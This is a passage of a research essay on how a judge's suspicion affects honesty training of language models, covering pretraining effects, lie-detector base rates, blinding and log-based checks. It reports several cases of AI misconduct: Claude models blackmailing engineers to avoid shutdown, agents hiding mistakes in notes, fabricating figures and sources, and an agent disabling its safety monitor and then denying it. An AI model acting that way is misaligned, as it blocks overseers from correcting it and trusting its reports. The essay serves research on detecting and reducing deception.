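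This is strong evidence that a model's honesty can depend on its beliefs about the grader, but weaker evidence about suspicion. The documents described what graders reward, not whether graders expect the model to lie, and they stated this in plain sentences. A model trained under a suspicious judge receives only scores and would have to infer the suspicion from them. It is also unclear how such a model would behave. If it believed the grader could catch lies, it might become more honest, at least while it believed someone was checking. If it believed the grader judged by appearances, it might focus on looking honest.

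A similar problem affects psychology experiments. Participants often guess a study's purpose and change their behavior to fit it. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that let them guess. A volunteer who has read about cruel prison guards and is assigned to play a guard may act cruelly because the researchers seem to want it. Language models begin reinforcement learning after being trained on a great deal of text about RLHF, reward models and tests for deception. If guessing the purpose of a prompt earns a higher score, training will make such guesses more common, even if the model has no hidden goal.

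The argument applied to suspicion is that a model that has read about lie tests could treat an ordinary question as one and answer like a suspect. If the model is only responding to cues, the behavior should fade in settings that don't look like tests, whereas a model with a hidden goal would keep pursuing it. The grader gap grew during training, which fits the argument, but the experiment measured how much the model follows its grader, not how it came to do so.

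### The character that an answer fits

A model trained on text learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters. One account, which Weckauff and colleagues use to explain their results, is that later training works partly by strengthening the characters who would have written the rewarded answers. A person who gives reckless medical advice is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so a model trained to give it becomes more malicious in general.

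Scores from a suspicious judge could have a similar effect. If the judge favors answers full of disclosures and apologies, the character that best fits those answers might be an AI with something to hide, or equally well someone who is merely fussy. The small Qwen model that began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately" after training with a lie detector could fit either description, and nobody asked it which AI it resembled.

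Narrow training can change how a model describes itself. According to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on wrong trivia answers or insecure code rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did. The full-sized GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code rated itself at 0.66 on the scale from good to evil but 0.33 on the scale from honest to dishonest. The higher ratings were accurate because those models had learned from examples of bad behavior, whereas a model that loses points for honest answers has no bad behavior to report.

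The text used to pretrain a model, before any of this training, also affects how it predicts an AI will behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, they added made-up documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

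They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios came from articles and matched the subjects of the added documents. Others came from textbooks, and no added document covered them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
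|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Documents about bad AI behavior raised the rate of misaligned actions by only 6 percentage points on scenarios like those in the documents, and not at all on the others. After all four models had gone through the same further training for safety and helpfulness, the model trained on those documents chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The effect of the good examples lasted better. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

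In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as believing that the cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on stories of AIs behaving well, and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, reduced this kind of misbehavior. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since good examples could help whatever the original cause was.

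This evidence concerns the text a model is trained on, not the scores it receives, and Tice and colleagues measured which actions a model chose, not whether it thought of itself as deceptive. But the results show that a model starts with expectations about how AIs behave, and that a modest amount of text can shift them. News stories about lying chatbots could therefore affect a model twice, first when it is trained on them and again when raters who have read them score its answers. An experiment on one of these effects would need to hold the other fixed.

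The wording of training prompts also affects what a model learns from an example. Inoculation prompting, a technique from 2025, adds a line to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior. The model can then learn the behavior as a response to that line, and is less likely to show it when the line is missing.

Prasanna and colleagues tested this with a harmless trait. They trained a weaker model on mathematics answers from a stronger one that had a hidden preference for owls, wolves or elephants. With ordinary training, the weaker model improved at mathematics but also picked up the preference. Inoculation prompting kept the gain in mathematics and greatly reduced the spread of the preference, which they measured by asking the model its favorite animal.

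A liking for owls is very different from dishonesty, and the weaker model learned by imitation, not from a judge's scores. But if a prompt can limit what a model learns from an example, a different prompt could also lead it to learn something worse. A penalty might teach a model something different after a prompt warning that people have caught it lying before than after a plain request for help.

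### Trained denials of consciousness

Developers can also give a model a description of itself on purpose. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) argues that many developers have trained models to deny having preferences or experiences, and that this amounts to training them to misreport themselves. The evidence is a benchmark of 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model was first asked to name a writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, then to write the piece, and then to answer a survey about the "texture or quality" of its thinking. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the first replies and denied experience in 18.0% of the surveys. Models that denied having preferences at the start later denied experience 52 to 63% of the time, compared with 10 to 16% for the rest.

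DeTure argues that models misreport their preferences, since they deny having any but choose prompts in patterned ways, often picking ones about consciousness. DeTure concludes that nobody should trust such a model's reports about its intentions either.

There are several reasons to doubt this. A model can favor some subjects without enjoying them, and a denial of consciousness may be true. To encourage honest reports, DeTure opened the survey with facts about how language models work and references to research on introspection, but these may also have encouraged models to report experiences they don't have. 84 of the 115 models rarely denied anything in either part, so denial doesn't look like an industry-wide policy.

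Where models do deny, developer policy could fully explain it. DeTure accepts that companies have understandable motives, such as not wanting to deceive users or encourage them to treat a chatbot as a person. But a rater who took any talk of feelings for manipulation would also push a model toward denial, and the finished model's denials would look the same. The benchmark tested finished models, so it can't show whether policy or raters' prejudice caused the denials. It does suggest that training can produce a consistent self-description that nobody can verify.

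### An experiment that would test it

The most direct test would be to train copies of one model with AI judges whose instructions differ by one sentence. That sentence would say that about 2%, 30% or 90% of this model's answers are deceptive, and a fourth version would leave it out. Every copy would get the same prompts, drawn from coding sessions with complete logs so that researchers know which reports are true. The judges would see the shortened logs that an ordinary rater sees.

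Including the 90% judge would help distinguish between two explanations. In the earlier arithmetic, suspicion distorts comparisons most when the prior is middling. If the model changes only because of these distorted comparisons, the copy trained by the 30% judge should change the most. If the model is somehow picking up the judge's general opinion of it, the copy trained by the 90% judge should change the most.

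Half of the copies would train on scores alone. The rest would also learn to predict the judge's written criticism, as in feedback modeling, to show whether the criticism has an effect beyond that of the scores. Researchers would then separately measure the copies' behavior, self-descriptions and guesses about graders.

| Question | Measurement after training | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model deceive more? | False reports of test runs, checked against the complete logs | How often it leaves out true reports |
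| Does it describe itself as deceptive? | Choice between descriptions of an honest and a deceptive AI, and admissions of things it didn't do | The same questions before training, and about AI in general |
| Does it act on a guess that graders distrust it? | Change in its answers after it reads documents saying that graders trust or distrust it | The same documents given to the original model |

The comparisons matter because models differ so much before training. For some habits, Llama 3.3 already confesses wrongly on a fifth of the questions, so a confession rate of 20% after training would not show that training had any effect. The same rate would be strong evidence of an effect in Qwen, which starts with a much lower rate.

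The experiment would need many repeated runs. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained one small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same recipe. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, although the reward did not take admissions into account. Even changing the order in which the computer added numbers, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic, could change the admission rate. Anyone who compared one run under a trusting judge with one under a suspicious judge could easily mistake this variation for an effect of suspicion.

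The admission rates in those 20 runs had a standard deviation of 0.189. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, researchers would need about 14 runs per judge for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 20 percentage points in the admission rate, and about 56 for a change of 10. Feng and colleagues halved the variation by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point on failed answers. That would cut the 56 runs to about 13, but the penalty might also reduce any effect of the judge's suspicion. These figures come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the variation was much smaller in brief tests on some other model families.

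No one seems to have published a study of this kind. The closest is by Højmark and colleagues, who also compared copies of one model that differed in a single belief. But they varied the model's belief about its grader, while the experiment described here would vary the grader's belief about the model.

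## When is suspicion justified, and how can it be kept from distorting scores?

Language models sometimes deceive people, so a judge who never expects it makes mistakes too. In the earlier example of the slow web page, a rater who suspects nothing picks the answer with the exact timing 62% of the time, whether the assistant measured the 1.9 seconds or made the number up. Training on such choices rewards invented timings as much as real ones.

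### What OpenAI reported about its own agents

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing accounts of its agents' misbehavior under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, the company found many cases in which the model concealed mistakes using notes it wrote to guide its later work. One note was "Be transparent only if asked". Another model couldn't find earnings figures for a California county and invented them. A third solved a question by running code, but its instructions asked for a citation, so it uploaded a file and cited that.

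The notes are stronger evidence of deception than the invented figures because they contain a plan to hide something from the people overseeing the model. The figures could have come from a habit of filling gaps, and an answer alone rarely shows whether the model intended to deceive. Forlini doesn't give the total number of answers, so these cases show that deception happens during training but not how often.

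The rate also changes from model to model. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If deception also fell, a prior that was right for Sol would be too high for Astra.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a judge catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 answers.

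| Share of answers that are deceptive | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 15% | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row. When deception is rare, most of the answers it flags are honest because honest answers are so much more common.

Developers can't count deceptive answers directly, but they can count flags. If f is the share of answers flagged, the share that are deceptive is

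(f − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1)

With flags on 34% of answers, the estimated rate of deception is 30%. If a new model drew half as many flags, on 17% of answers, the estimate would fall by more than two-thirds, to about 9%. The second estimate holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same on the new model. They may not, since the lie detectors that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested flagged far more honest answers when those answers were unfamiliar.

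### What the two errors cost

Let M be the cost of rewarding a deceptive answer, F the cost of penalizing an honest one, and P the probability of deception after the judge has read the answer. Letting the answer pass costs P·M on average, and penalizing it costs (1 − P)·F. Penalizing is the cheaper choice when

P > F / (F + M)

If rewarding a lie is four times as bad as penalizing an honest answer, the threshold is 0.2. A flag then justifies action when 30% of answers are deceptive, but not when 2% are. If rewarding a lie is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the flag justifies action in both cases. Popov makes a similar point about judges that score a document differently when its filename changes. Whether to tolerate that bias depends on how much each kind of error harms the people who decide and the people whose work they assess.

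F is easy to underestimate in training, where a penalty for one honest report also makes later ones rarer.

The harm of missing deception can justify a low threshold for suspicion, but the judge's prior still has to be accurate. A prior is justified if it matches how often this model deceives on this kind of task, and if the judge revises it when that rate changes. Developers can check this where they know the truth. Among answers to which the judge gives a 30% chance of deception, about 30% should be deceptive. A biased judge fails this check or keeps the same opinion whatever the results.

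In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's annotations of tables about emissions. The AI's errors were mistakes, not lies. People with more negative views of AI "corrected" more annotations that were already right, but they were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors through. Whether the first three screens showed correct or faulty annotations hardly affected how people treated the next seven. People seem to have brought their attitudes with them instead of learning from the AI's record, so the same skepticism would probably have made them less accurate with a better AI.

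### Hiding the source

Blinding removes the suspicion that comes from knowing or guessing who produced an answer. The earlier rater gave answer B a prior of 0.3 because of its source's reputation and answer A a prior of 0.02, and picked B about 16% of the time. A rater who knows only that each answer is equally likely to come from either source gives both a prior of 0.16 and picks B about 42% of the time. That is still well below the trusting rater's 62%, because B's exact timing looks as suspicious as before.

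Blinding hides useful evidence when a model's reputation for deception is deserved. It also does little for the most common kind of training pair, in which both answers come from the same model.

The source can show up outside the byline. Popov's judges reacted to a filename, and Marioriyad and colleagues found that AI judges favored answers with a recent date and rarely mentioned the date in their reasons. Writing "unknown" in place of a name can also affect judgments. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped the labels "human" and "unknown", GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer changed by 7 percentage points. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" changed it by 18 points. Leaving out the source line is safer, though it may not satisfy human raters, since participants in Nahar and colleagues' survey overwhelmingly ranked comments with no stated source last.

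Style can also reveal the source, as can the choice of content, such as the story elements that Chae and colleagues used. A judge may also react to style without recognizing the source. Liu and colleagues found that four of five AI judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average.

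Developers could have another model rewrite every answer in one style before judges score it. But rewriting might drop a "probably" or round off a figure, and a judge of honesty needs those details. None of these studies trained a model on blinded scores, so they show only how judges' scores change.

### Testing judges with known answers and swapped labels

To use the base-rate arithmetic, developers need the judge's error rates. They can measure these on answers whose honesty they know, such as reports from coding sessions with complete logs. The main difficulty is collecting enough such answers. If a judge wrongly flags 10 of 100 honest answers, its true rate of wrongly flagging honest answers could plausibly be from 5.5% to 17%. When 2% of answers are deceptive and the judge catches 90% of them, the share of its flags that are correct could therefore be from about 10% to 25%. Reports are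 also easier to label true or false than honest or deceptive, so such a test mostly measures how well the judge spots false claims.

The test must match the conditions in which developers will use the judge. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) compared AI judges under two scoring methods. Gemma-4 rated its own answers 0.89 points higher than other models' answers with one method and 4.38 points lower with the other. In Popov's trials, Claude Sonnet gave one exam answer an average of 3.56 out of 10 when run through one service and 5.57 when run through different software, although both runs put the full text in the prompt under a plain filename.

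Swapping labels on identical text is easier because nobody needs to know the right score. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's news article about Germani and Spitale's experiment, recommends running each evaluation with and without the source, or checking the results with a second model. Any difference between the runs with and without the source comes from the label or from chance.

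Random variation makes a single swap unreliable. About 95% of Gemini's individual scores in Popov's first study fell within half a point of the average for the same document and label. With that much variation, a developer would need roughly 25 runs per label to reliably detect a label effect of 0.2 points. Averaging over documents can also hide the effect. Gemini gave files named for "Chen" and "Sergey" almost the same average score, but it scored the Chen file 0.24 points higher on the exam answer and 0.35 lower on the book extract.

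Developers could measure suspicion the same way, by scoring each answer twice, once with a sentence saying that the model often lies and once without it, and seeing which answers lose the most points. This comparison can't detect suspicion that the judge holds in both cases, and it doesn't show which score is more accurate. Like blinding, swap tests have so far been used to study judges, not to show that a model trained with a better-tested judge is more honest.

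### Asking for evidence before a verdict

A rater who has to point to evidence can't mark an answer down on a feeling alone. The evidence has to be something another person can check, such as the line in a log that contradicts a claim. General reasons are less useful, because judges often leave out what influenced them. The requirement also lets more lies through, since a rater may be right to doubt an answer without being able to prove anything.

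The best evidence comes from an experiment that gave raters evidence instead of asking them for it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, which more careful raters had already labeled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

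Jain and colleagues then took the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident and varied how much of its work people saw. Showing only the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and left it about the same where the verdict was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help. The verdict let people follow the fact-checker instead of checking the quotations themselves.

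By a later round, the same pool of raters had become better at the task with practice, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the fact-checker's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters with no help.

### When people reject a correct accusation

People can also wrongly reject an automated accusation of deception. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged short accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, shown on a slider from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful, and participants gave their own judgments on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for about half of the participants and 54% of the time for the rest.

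When a detector called an account deceptive, people moved an average of 17 points out of 100 toward "truthful" with the better detector and 22 with the worse one. When it called an account truthful, they moved only 3 and 8 points toward "deceptive", respectively. People moved further toward "truthful" when the accusation was more confident.

Some of this could be a habit of avoiding the ends of a slider. That habit should affect both kinds of verdict equally, but Loconte and colleagues found that the size of people's corrections, regardless of direction, grew with confidence only for accusations. The corrections also made judgments less accurate. Accuracy here is the chance that a true account gets a more truthful score than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The better detector scored 0.90 alone, and people using it scored 0.76.

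Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. People who thought they were better than the detector departed further from its verdicts, although the link was modest. People also tend to assume honesty, and falsely calling someone a liar has negative social consequences. Participants had no money at stake and weren't told what would happen to the accused, so they may have been more or less cautious than paid raters would be.

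In Cundy and Gleave's training method, a simulated reviewer recognized every lie that the lie detector flagged. With a detector that catches 90% of lies, the average lie scores −0.7 points and an honest answer scores 1. If real reviewers accepted 30% of the flagged lies, the average lie would score 0.11, so honesty would still score higher, but by much less.

Participants trusted an AI's verdict too much in the fact-checking experiment and too little in the lie-detection experiment, possibly because calling a sentence inaccurate doesn't accuse anyone. The accounts in the lie-detection experiment came from people, and raters may be less reluctant to accuse a chatbot. A developer who wants to show raters automated flags should therefore first test how the flags affect those raters, using answers whose honesty is known.

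### Leaving doubtful answers unscored

Judges can also decline to score an answer. Suppose the loss is 0.4 points for leaving an answer unscored, 1 for penalizing an honest answer, and 4 for rewarding a deceptive one. To minimize expected loss, a judge should pass an answer if the probability of deception is below 0.1, penalize it above 0.6, and abstain in between. The judge would therefore abstain on the flagged answer at a base rate of 2%, which had a 0.16 probability of being deceptive, and on the exact timing that the suspicious rater thought was 56% likely to be a lie.

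Recording a tie pulls the two answers' rewards together, whereas abstaining drops the pair and lets other comparisons determine the gap between those rewards. If judges abstain on every report that has a truncated log, the reward model has to generalize from other reports to score these, and may do so badly.

Developers can send doubtful cases to someone else instead of dropping them. Jain and colleagues let the AI fact-checker decide the sentences on which it was confident and gave the other 280 to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people 71.3%. The combination raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the AI's evidence, though those people had more practice, which may account for some of the gain.

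A similar method could work for comparisons. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people agreed with one another more on pairs of answers that AI ratings clearly separated, so the remaining pairs could go to a larger group of raters. Extra raters wouldn't remove a bias that most of them share, though, such as the one Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect in strained raters.

An AI judge can also predict how divided people would be, instead of picking a single winner. The method in *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains a judge to do this, which made its probabilities match people's choices more closely and made it less sensitive to the order of the answers. The method has been tested in training a judge, but not in training a model that learns from that judge. But a judge trained this way on suspicious raters would accurately reproduce their suspicion.

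### Checking the claim against the record

In many cases the judge doesn't need to decide whether the model meant to deceive. If the assistant reports that 200 tests passed, a complete log shows whether they did. A true report earns full reward, whatever the judge thinks of the model, and a false one loses points. This is unfair in one respect, because an honest mistake loses as many points as a lie, but both misinform the user equally. If the log breaks off, the judge should record the claim as unchecked rather than false.

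In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent moving a program to a new system had removed the program's safety monitor and then told the user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI could establish that the statement was false, but it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behavior. A judge with the same records could penalize the false statement without deciding why the agent behaved that way.

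Records also help with the most deceptive cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent combined deception with exceeding its permissions. In 5 of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught every case. But the list includes only incidents that somebody discovered, and the agent in OpenAI's October report did remove a monitor. Developers therefore need to keep the records where the agent can't change them.

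A superficial check can also fail. A judge who only confirmed that the source existed would have rewarded the model that uploaded a file in order to cite it. Judges have to check where a source came from and whether it supports the claim, but this takes time, and full logs can be too long for a human rater to read.

This remedy has the most relevant evidence from training, though it is indirect. Accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues trained with the full stories, but they also used a newer model. The lie-detector experiments relied on a reviewer who knew the facts, but that reviewer was simulated.

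Many statements can't be checked against a record. A log can show that the assistant added an index to the database, but not whether speed was its real reason. An answer can also mislead without containing a false statement, as when the museum assistant was asked about the gala and didn't mention the counterfeit vase. To catch that, a judge needs to know what the model knew and decide whether it should have told the user, and the judge's expectations about the model's honesty can still affect that decision.
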